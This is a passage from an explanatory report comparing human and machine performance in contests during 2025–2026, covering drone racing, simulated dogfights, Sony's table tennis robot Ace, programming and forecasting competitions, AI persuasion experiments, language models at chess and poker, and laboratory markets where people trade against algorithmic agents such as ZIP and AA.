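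That ability helped decide the next championship, in January 2026. In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Dajani (2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute 5–4. Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last race, the drone clipped a gate and could not continue. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover from a crash and their drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by a nearby drone could also make their drone lose control.

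A 5–4 result is too close to show that Kim was the better racer, and he faced a different team's drone from the one that won in 2025. By early 2026, neither human pilots nor autonomous drones were reliably ahead. The sensor rules contributed to this balance, since drones that received their positions from cameras around the track had already recorded much faster laps than expert pilots in 2022.

### Air combat

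In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated fights between F-16 fighter jets. A program from the company Heron Systems beat seven other programs and then an experienced F-16 pilot, 5–0. The aircraft could use only guns, and the program received its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in a real fight has to judge by eye.

The program often won by flying straight at the pilot and firing as the two aircraft closed. Air Force training rules prohibit this because the aircraft could collide. A simulated collision does no real damage, so part of the program's advantage came from taking a risk that its opponent had learned to avoid. The program also aimed extremely precisely in the brief moments when a shot was possible. The trials therefore show that software could win this particular contest, but provide little evidence about tactics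 with missiles, several aircraft or uncertain information.

DARPA and the Air Force later put such software into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not need to take over during the fights. DARPA did not publish who won. The flights are evidence that the software could manoeuvre a real jet safely at close range, which the simulation could not establish.

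### A robot that plays table tennis

Much more has been published about Sony's robot Ace. It is an arm with two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and it plays table tennis on a standard table under official rules. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports ball speeds above 20 metres per second and spin above 160 revolutions per second.

Sony AI's table tennis robot uses nine ordinary cameras around the court to locate the ball 200 times per second. Three more sensors follow the ball with mirrors and measure its spin. They register only changes in brightness, so they don't have to wait for the next complete image. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the whole system responds in 20.2 milliseconds, about half of which is spent detecting the ball, whereas elite players need about 230. At 20 metres per second, a ball travels 0.4 metres in 20 milliseconds and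 4.6 metres in 230. The table is only 2.74 metres long, so a person facing a hard shot must start moving before seeing much of the ball's flight, judging from the opponent's posture and habits.

Ace learned its strokes in simulation, starting from shots that Sony had recorded in human play. During training, one neural network controlled the robot using imperfect sensor readings like those in a real match. A second network, called a privileged critic, received the exact state of the simulated ball and estimated how well the rally was going. These estimates guided changes to the first network, which learned to combine noisy readings and predict where the ball would go. Only training required the critic, so Ace could play real matches without access to the ball's exact state.

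In April 2025 Sony's table tennis robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained for more than ten years at about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* reports that Ace scored 16 points directly from serves against the elite players. In December 2025 Ace played two elite players and two professionals and lost only to one professional, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*.

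Ace then played eight more professionals between February and April 2026. The table gives the results from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Each match was best of three games, and some opponents played several matches.

| Player | Competes in | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | women's | 5 | 100% | yes |
| Miyuu Kihara | women's | 13 | 100% | yes |
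| Shiomi | women's | 32 | 75%, then 100% three weeks later | no |
| Nagao | women's | 195 | 100% | no |
| Ryuzaki | men's | 99 | 33% | yes |
| Okano | men's | 179 | 100% | no |
| Igarashi | men's | 211 | 50% | yes |
| Ono | men's | 296 | 0% | no |

Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in the team event, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The results are consistent with the estimate for women, but the estimate for men looks too high, since Ace won none of its matches against Ono and only half of those against Igarashi. Such short matches are also a noisy measure of skill, and the opponents were unfamiliar with the robot.

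Sony changed both the robot's software and its hardware between 2025 and 2026, so the improvement cannot be credited to judgement alone. The engineers enlarged the neural networks, added recorded shots from professional matches to the training, and rewarded the robot for moving early to where it would hit the ball. They also installed stronger motors, removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base, and cut the time needed to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

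### What Sony limited

Sony designed its table tennis robot, Ace, to have speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's. Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, says in the Los Angeles Times article *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that it is "very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot", one that could suck in the ball and fire it back faster than anyone could return it. Sony instead wanted Ace to win through decisions, tactics and, to some extent, skill.

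The limits did rule out raw power as an explanation. In the 2026 matches, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals and with less spin than their most heavily spun shots. Hirano found that it made no mistakes in a steady rally and always seemed to be waiting where she aimed.

Sony did not limit what Ace could see or how soon it could respond. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, objected that a person with two eyes has little chance against so many cameras, and said that Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques". The objection is reasonable if the aim is to compare judgement, because Ace can read the spin from the ball, while a person has to infer much of it from the opponent's stroke. By contrast, the rules in Abu Dhabi would not have allowed a drone to use cameras placed around the course.

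Delaying Ace's sensor data by 200 milliseconds and repeating the matches would directly test whether it needs its speed advantage to win. For the test to be fair, Ace would have to be retrained with the delay, because it learned to play with faster data and would probably do much worse otherwise. The matches that Sony AI describes all used the fast system, so they show that Ace can beat professionals without hitting harder than they do, but not whether it still could if it didn't see and react faster.

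Ace also has the advantage of showing no visible reactions, so professionals can't use their skill at reading an opponent. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it in December 2025, said this made it impossible to sense which shots were difficult for it. Hirano made the same complaint.

### Where people still had an edge

In Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), project leader Peter Dürr says that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that Sony is still working on this. Rui Takenaka, an elite player, gave an example. When she served with complex spin, Ace returned complex spin, which gave her trouble, but a simple serve with little spin drew a simpler return that she could attack. She considers this the main reason she won.

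Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that Ace mostly learned how to execute shots and could still improve its tactics during a rally and its strategy over a match. The evidence that people adapt better is still limited. Shiomi won a quarter of her matches on her first day against Ace and none when she returned three weeks later, but Sony may have improved the robot in the meantime. Many matches against an unchanged robot would be a better test.

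People also had more versatile bodies. In August 2026 a humanoid robot made by Galbot played tennis against the former champion Zheng Jie in Beijing. It returned forehands and backhands, but Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that it lost its balance on a high ball and fell on its back. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) explains that humanoids playing table tennis at the same event had no onboard vision and relied on ten cameras around the table. Ace avoids both problems because it doesn't have to stand up or carry its cameras.

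In 2026, humans had real advantages in recovering from a crash, changing tactics in mid-match and coping with unfamiliar lighting, and no rule protected those advantages. Their parity in shot speed depended on the hardware, since Sony could have given Ace a more powerful arm. The close drone races depended on the ban on external cameras. Professionals' superior spin is an intermediate case, because stronger motors had already helped Ace produce more spin.

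Organisers can also exclude people from a contest. The AI Grand Prix, a drone competition whose final is planned for November 2026 in Ohio, bans human pilots and hardware changes so that teams compete only on their software (DRONELIFE, 2026).

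## General-purpose AI models in programming, debate and forecasting contests

Engineers built Libratus for poker and Ace for table tennis, and neither can do anything else, so their victories are weak evidence of how machines would do in contests that nobody has built one for. General-purpose models could enter those contests, because the same model can write a program, argue about tax policy and estimate the chance that a company will go public. By late 2026 such models had beaten the world's best competitive programmers, been more persuasive than professional canvassers and roughly caught up with expert forecasters, but models from early 2026 still attempted illegal moves in chess.

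The entrants were general-purpose to varying degrees. Most were general models with some extra software around them, and a few had extra training for the contest.

### Programming contests in 2025

The Japanese company AtCoder runs two kinds of programming contest. Algorithm contests set problems with exact answers, so a program is either right or wrong. Heuristic contests set a problem that is too hard to solve exactly, such as planning a factory's production, and rank the programs by the quality of their solutions. Each year the 12 best human performers in each division compete in the World Tour Finals in Tokyo.

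An OpenAI model entered the heuristic final in July 2025. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants had ten hours for one problem and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. The model led for most of the contest but finished second after the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* gives the final scores as 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of about 9.5%. Psyho had once worked for OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. According to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), he had hardly slept for three days. One problem is too few to show which of the top two was the better programmer.

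OpenAI did even better at that year's World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams of three share one computer for five hours. Its system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it trained no model specifically for the contest, which makes the result better evidence of general ability than a win by a specially trained system would have been. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12, and an experimental model solved the other on its ninth submission.

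On 14 December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 people, the first AI victory in a heuristic contest. Contestants had four hours to write a program that planned production over 500 steps. The program could buy machines that made apples, machines that made those machines, and so on, which made early purchases very important.

The agent's program first built a rough plan and then improved it by simulated annealing. This method makes a random change to the plan and keeps it if the score rises. If the score falls by d, the method may still keep the change, with probability

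e^(−d/T),

where T shrinks over time. A change that costs 10 points survives 37% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 2. The early tolerance for losses helps the program leave a mediocre plan that no small change can improve. The agent's program also rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, and it gave machines a value before they had started working. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models, and said that the agent found a method he had not anticipated.

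The agent spent about $1,300 and called two general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute. This was its best result in a long series of these contests, including one in May 2025 in which it came 21st of about 1,000. Its rating over the whole series placed it only 66th among active contestants.

### The 2026 AtCoder finals

OpenAI won both divisions of the 2026 finals, and neither result was close. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people. According to 안's *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, programs placed mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 stage to produce 100 required levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the layout.

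The contest lasted two days, with no submissions accepted overnight. A human briefly led on the second day, but OpenAI's system finished close to the maximum score, with about seven times as many points as the best human. This ratio is hard to interpret in a contest of this kind. Psyho gave a more useful measure, guessing that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system.

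The algorithm final lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300, the combined value of the first, second and fourth problems. No human solved the third or the fifth.

One contestant solved the first problem before the system did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system needed about three hours for the fourth problem and solved the fifth after nearly six hours and five wrong submissions. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of software that let it use more computing during the contest. He said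 that OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

### Equal time and unequal computing

All of these contests gave people and machines the same number of hours. According to reports of the 2025 final, everyone also used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder, but this presumably means the computers that ran the finished programs, which would not limit how much computing OpenAI used to write them.

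*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. The best student scored 498.27. The system worked on the problems during the official contest, without internet access and within the students' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

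The system used up to 760 Nvidia processors, or as many as 7,600 processor-hours over two five-hour sessions, compared with ten hours of one student's time. In each of four rounds per problem, it wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. It then wrote up to 1,000 more, ran them on test cases it had devised, and submitted the ten that did best. Over six problems, it could write up to 10,800 programs and submit 300.

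Much of the system's performance came from making so many attempts. On the previous year's problems, a general version of the same model averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem, far below the 438 needed for a gold medal. With five rounds of attempts and feedback, it averaged 502. The system's advantage over the best student was also less secure than the official-time result suggests. When Ficek and colleagues later ran a standard version of the system five times on the 2026 problems, it scored between 495 and 546, so at least one run fell just short of the student's score.

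Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the contestants did not have equal resources. It would be unfair to conclude that the model reasons better than the student, since a thousand students pooling their attempts would also outscore one. But in a contest that limits only time and submissions, a company can use as many processors as it can afford, and the student still loses. Sakana AI spent $1,300, which suggests that winning is not always expensive.

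### Persuasion and debate

Persuasion is zero-sum when two campaigns want the same vote. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Software randomly matched each participant with a person or a model for a text chat, without telling them which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy issues, usually for about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

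The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were more persuasive than every group. In the first two experiments, they moved opinion by 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. In the third, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the models moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

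Hackenburg and colleagues then gave some debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also slowed one version of the AI to the debaters' speed and shortened its messages. Sony has not reported this kind of test for its table tennis robot.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
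|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so its advantage over them seems to come from how much it can write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. But the experiment changed both delay and length, so it cannot separate their effects, and groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways.

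In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign that reached people just before a vote would lose less of the effect.

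The format suited the machine in some respects. Everyone communicated by text, the persuaders were strangers to the participants, and people could neither paste in prepared answers nor type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser at the door or a trusted friend might do better. The persuaders also never argued against each other, so the experiments don't show who would win if both addressed the same voter. *This House Debates AI* tested an older model directly against people. Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of the judgements, or about half, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, and ranked sixth among the 21 participants. It was much weaker than the models Hackenburg and colleagues used.

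### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters in a tournament assign probabilities to future events and receive scores when the results are known. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Because nobody knows the answers in advance, a model cannot have memorised them.

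In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its tournament for the first months of 2026 suggested faster progress. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of leading AI systems into another, and compared the teams on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professional team did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team tended to win by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every AI system.

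ForecastBench, a separate, ongoing test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 the superforecasters' firm, Good Judgment, disputed claims that AI had caught up with them. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed to questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. On these questions the superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039, and the best AI system had 0.059. A forecaster would roughly match the superforecasters' score by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 80%, and the AI system's score by always giving it 76%.

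That lead ended in July, when a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on these questions for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On all questions together, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. This evidence is limited because the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

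On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning a large contest depends partly on luck, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Luck is a less likely explanation for three places in the top five, and that result fits the other evidence. By autumn 2026 the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters, though nobody had shown a clear lead under matched conditions.

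The leading systems combine general models with software that searches for news, divides a question into parts and averages several forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that such a system can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. As in programming, people and machines face the same deadline but do very different amounts of work before it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts ordinary chatbots only about six months behind the specialised systems. It also identifies a weakness on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. AI did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and experts still thought it was behind superforecasters. Some developers also bet real money on their systems' forecasts, which is a different test from a tournament.

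### Language models at chess and poker

Chess programs overtook people about twenty years ago, and poker programs did so in 2017. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how general-purpose models perform at both games. In the project, which is on Google's competition platform Kaggle, ten leading models as of February 2026 played each other at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through discussion. The table compares the models' chess ratings, set so that the weakest model has zero, with their poker winnings.

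| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Skill at one game was evidently a poor guide to skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro led at Werewolf and, by the Elo formula, should score about 90% against GPT-5.2 at chess, but it lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won more than any other model. The poker results are unlikely to be luck, since each pair of models played 20,000 hands and played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time.

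The chess ratings in the table cannot be compared with human ones, because they come only from games between the models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also matched the models against the chess program Stockfish at several skill levels, but this links the ratings to an outside scale only approximately. The illegal moves are more direct evidence of a basic weakness. The models received the position and the earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves, and a model that failed four times in one turn to give a legal move lost the game. Weaker models made more of these errors as the game went on.

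In the GTO Wizard benchmark of March 2026, slightly newer models faced a much stronger opponent. GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. GPT-5.2's large winnings in *Game Arena* were therefore mostly due to weak opponents.

Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. It also played too predictably, raising again after an opponent's opening raise only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so it did not exploit this. GPT-5.3 would probably have lost more to an opponent that did.

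### Why the results are so uneven

The difference is partly due to the opponents. OpenAI's programming system had to beat people, whereas GPT-5.3 faced GTO Wizard AI, which is itself superhuman. A model could lose to that program and still be better than most human players. The benchmarks are also older than the programming results. Neither included GPT-5.6 or any later model, so they may understate what models could do by the end of 2026.

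Another reason is that a programmer can test an answer before relying on it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If it can recognise a correct program, its chance of finding one in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

Suppose the same model makes a losing mistake on 2% of its chess moves. Its chance of playing 40 moves without one is 0.98^40, or about 0.45. Real attempts are not independent, and tests can miss errors, but the calculation shows how an unreliable model can do very well at programming and badly at chess.

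Extra computing also helped more in programming than in poker. Repeated attempts and feedback raised the Nvidia model's IOI score by about two-thirds. When Provost and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 at poker, a higher reasoning setting raised the cost from $288 to $1,041, but the model's losses fell only from 18.2 to 16 big blinds per 100 hands, a difference well within the margin of error. A model allowed to write and run its own poker solver might do much better, but the test would then measure a different skill.

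Training probably matters too. When Ficek and colleagues trained a small model on 1.2 million worked solutions to programming problems, its score for a single attempt at the IOI problems rose from 130 to 280. The models in *Game Arena* played without additional training for the games. Their weakness at chess may mean only that developers have had little reason to work on it.

Programming and forecasting contests also differ from chess and poker in that competitors work independently on the same task. An opponent who knew how GPT-5.3 plays poker could fold all but the strongest hands whenever it re-raised. The AtCoder finalists could not have exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's system this way, even if they had known about them.

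## Laboratory markets with human and software traders

Traders in a market affect one another's results directly, unlike contestants in a programming competition, who work separately. Economists have studied small artificial markets in the laboratory since the late 1950s, and in 2001 a team at IBM published the first experiment with people and software in the same market. Such experiments are the closest finance has to an even match between the two, because the experimenter can give both sides identical tasks.

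### How the experiments work

Most large financial exchanges use the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers post prices at any time and trade whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. The economist Vernon Smith ran it as a classroom game, which he described in 1962. Each buyer receives a value, the most they may pay for a unit, and each seller receives a cost, the least they may accept. Nobody knows anyone else's figure. The market closes after a few minutes, everyone receives new units, and another trading "day" begins.

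Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review that the UK government commissioned from Bristol University researchers in 2011, gives the example of a buyer who values an item at $1.50 and a seller whose cost is $0.20. If they trade at $1.00, the buyer earns $0.50 and the seller $0.80. Both benefit, since neither earns anything without a trade, but their bargaining over the price is zero-sum because they earn $1.30 together at any price.

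The equilibrium price is the one at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Researchers use it to measure how well each trader did:

efficiency = profit earned / profit the trader would have earned if all trades had taken place at the equilibrium price.

If the equilibrium price is 200, a buyer with a value of 250 should earn 50. A buyer who pays 190 earns 60, which is an efficiency of 120%. The extra 10 comes out of the seller's profit.

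Smith found that small groups of people soon earned almost all the available profit between them. In 1993 the economists Gode and Sunder found that programs naming random prices did nearly as well in some markets, as long as the programs could not trade at a loss. High total profit is therefore weak evidence of skill, so researchers comparing people with software have to look at how the two groups divide the profit. They typically use six people and six algorithmic traders, called agents. Half of each group buy and half sell, and each person is matched with an agent that has the same values or costs.

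### The ZIP trading rule

The best-known agent is ZIP, short for Zero-Intelligence Plus. The computer scientist Dave Cliff designed it in 1996 to find out how little intelligence a program needs to reach the equilibrium price reliably. A ZIP buyer sets its bid by subtracting a profit margin from its value:

bid = value × (1 − margin).

It then watches the market. If a trade takes place below its current bid, it raises its margin, because it could apparently have paid less. If a seller finds a buyer at a price above its bid, or if another buyer bids more and still finds no seller, it lowers its margin. In simplified form, each change moves the bid part of the way towards the price the agent has just observed:

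new bid = old bid + β × (observed price − old bid),

where β is the learning rate. The full rule also adds a small random amount and smooths the changes over time.

Suppose a buyer has a value of $2.00 and a margin of 25%, so it bids $1.50, and β is 0.3. After a trade at $1.40, it cuts its bid to $1.47, a margin of 26.5%. If someone had instead accepted a seller's offer at $1.70, the buyer would have raised its bid to $1.56, a margin of 22%. Sellers follow the same rules in reverse. The margin can't fall below zero, so an agent never trades at a loss.

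GD, named after its inventors Gjerstad and Dickhaut, uses recent quotes and trades to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price. It then picks the price with the highest expected profit. AA, or Adaptive Aggressive, keeps a running estimate of the equilibrium price and adjusts how much profit it gives up for a better chance of trading.

These agents are all simple, but that need not be a disadvantage. Miller and Palmer report that a simple rule of thumb did better than more complex statistical methods in a tournament of trading programs that began at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990.

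### The agents' early victories

IBM's experiment appeared in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001). The team ran six sessions with equal numbers of people and agents. The agents used ZIP in two sessions and a modified GD in the other four. They paused for about a second between actions in five sessions and about five seconds in the other. According to Foresight, the agents' average efficiency was 102.6% and the people's was 87.6%, and the people did worse in every session. This surprised the IBM team, because people and agents had each come close to 100% in markets of their own. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed far from equilibrium.

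The first replication came ten years later, in 2011. *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, by De Luca and Cliff, reported nine sessions with ZIP, AA and GDX, a version of GD that also weighs trading now against trading later. Each session had ten three-minute rounds. The participants had no professional trading experience. Each was paid £20, and the two best received bonuses of £40 and £20.

| Agent | Agents' efficiency | People's efficiency | Agents' lead in profit |
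|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 107.8% | 86.7% | 27% |
| GDX | 104.0% | 86.6% | 23% |
| ZIP | 101.4% | 94.1% | 9% |

Every trader had about the same potential profit, so these figures also show how much of the profit people missed went to the agents. Against AA, people fell 13.3 points short of their equilibrium profit while the agents gained 7.8 points. More than half of the people's shortfall therefore went to the agents, and the rest was lost because profitable trades did not happen or the wrong traders made them. Against ZIP, people fell 5.9 points short but the agents gained only 1.4, so ZIP's lead came mostly from people missing opportunities.

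De Luca and Cliff concluded from three sessions per agent that AA might be the best published strategy. Later researchers ran more than a million simulated markets and found that GDX routinely beats AA when conditions vary enough, so three sessions were too few to settle the ranking.

### Why people won in 2011

Foresight questioned whether the agents would keep their lead in a more realistic market. In Smith's design, everyone receives new units at the same time, which favours whoever acts first. Real traders come and go at different times, and currency markets run around the clock. The Bristol researchers therefore kept their market open for 20 minutes and gave each trader a new unit about every half-minute.

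The researchers ran ten sessions, four with finance professionals at a trading conference and six with postgraduate students. People averaged 95% efficiency and the agents 90%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The agents did better under only one of the five sets of conditions, and only slightly. The researchers suggested that IBM's result might have been an artefact of the daily restocking, and warned that their own might be an artefact of the order in which units arrived.

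Two features of the software mattered more. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) describes an error in the AA agents. They accepted the best available price whenever the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer was less than 15% of the price, although the designer had intended 1%. If the highest bid was 190 and the lowest offer 210, the gap was 10%, so a faulty AA buyer would pay 210 at once instead of bidding 191 and waiting.

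The agents could also have only one order in the market at a time, while people could have several, so an agent with three profitable units to sell had to offer them one after another. In *Why Robots Failed* (2015), De Luca tested both problems in 24 ten-minute sessions with economics students in Madrid. The table shows who earned more under each combination.

| Agents' orders | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 15% |
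|---|---|---|
| One at a time | agents, by 3.4% | people, by 18.4% |
| Several at once | agents, by 3.6% | no clear difference |

People won clearly only when the agents had both the error and the limit of one order. The error was specific to AA, so it cannot explain why ZIP agents had also lost in 2011. The order limit might explain that loss, but De Luca tested only AA.

His 24 sessions are weaker evidence than they seem because they involved only four groups of six students. Each combination appears to have had its own group, which played six times, so one unusually good group could account for part of the 18.4%. The results for agents with the correct threshold are more secure, because Cartlidge and Cliff report similar results from 23 sessions in Bristol, where efficiency was 98.9% for the agents and 97.6% for the people.

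The Bristol review was therefore probably right that the design mattered, but probably wrong that it accounted for the agents' whole advantage. Properly working AA agents led by between 1% and 4% when units arrived gradually, compared with 27% under daily restocking. The experiments differed in other ways too, but people probably do much better when they have time to set up their orders. The agents' lead with gradual arrivals was small even though they traded much faster than people. In Madrid, they typically completed a profitable trade within two seconds of receiving the unit, while people took 10 to 20 seconds.

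### Faster agents and separate markets

The Bristol researchers also varied the agents' speed. In their first test, people's efficiency was 96.3% when the agents acted every ten seconds and 90.6% when they acted every tenth of a second. The agents' own efficiency hardly changed. In *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues concluded that slower agents made the whole market more efficient. However, these agents had the faulty 15% threshold. With the threshold at 1%, speed had no clear effect on anyone's efficiency.

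The agents' speed affected who traded with whom. If equal numbers of people and agents are matched at random, half of all trades should pair a person with an agent. About half did when the agents acted every second or every ten seconds. When they acted every tenth of a second, significantly more than half of the trades were between two people or between two agents. Cartlidge and Cliff compare this to a pattern in real share prices, which rose or fell sharply and then recovered within 1.5 seconds more than 18,000 times between 2006 and 2011. People can hardly take part in trading that fast. The laboratory market did not produce such price jumps, so it supports only part of the comparison.

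Fast agents can take less from people when they trade mostly with each other. The agents that acted every tenth of a second earned 1.8% more than people, and those that acted every ten seconds earned 0.4% more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### When fast agents concede too quickly

An experiment at Wuhan University, published in 2023, found that speed can be a serious disadvantage. It was much larger than the earlier studies, with 746 students and 17 versions of the market, nearly all of which the researchers ran eight times. The agents used the ZIP algorithm, and fast ones acted about once a second while slow ones acted about once every five seconds.

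In balanced markets, each side had three people and three software agents. Fast software buyers earned more than their human counterparts, by about a fifth of an average trader's profit. Fast software sellers and slow software buyers earned less than their human counterparts, and slow software sellers showed no clear difference. The experiment therefore reproduced IBM's result only for fast buyers. Total efficiency was above 98%, so one trader's extra profit came almost entirely from other traders.

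The largest differences appeared when all the traders on one side of the market were agents and all those on the other were people. The table shows how much of the available profit the first-named side captured, depending on its members. The other side was always human.

| Side | People | Slow agents | Fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers facing six buyers | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Six buyers facing six sellers | 50% | 53% | 17% |
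| Two sellers facing six buyers | 61% | 62% | under 29% |
| One seller facing six buyers | 76% | 86% | at most 35% |
| Six buyers facing one seller | 18% | 17% | 2% |

In theory, a monopolist could earn 89% of the available profit in this market. Slow agents came close to that share, but fast agents lost most of it to buyers. Human buyers earned more than three times as much from fast agents as from human monopolists.

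The researchers' explanation is that fast agents make concessions too quickly. Suppose a seller with a cost of 100 starts by asking 300, and gives up 3% of its remaining profit each time it acts without making a sale. If it acts every second, after a minute it is asking

100 + 200 × 0.97^60 ≈ 132.

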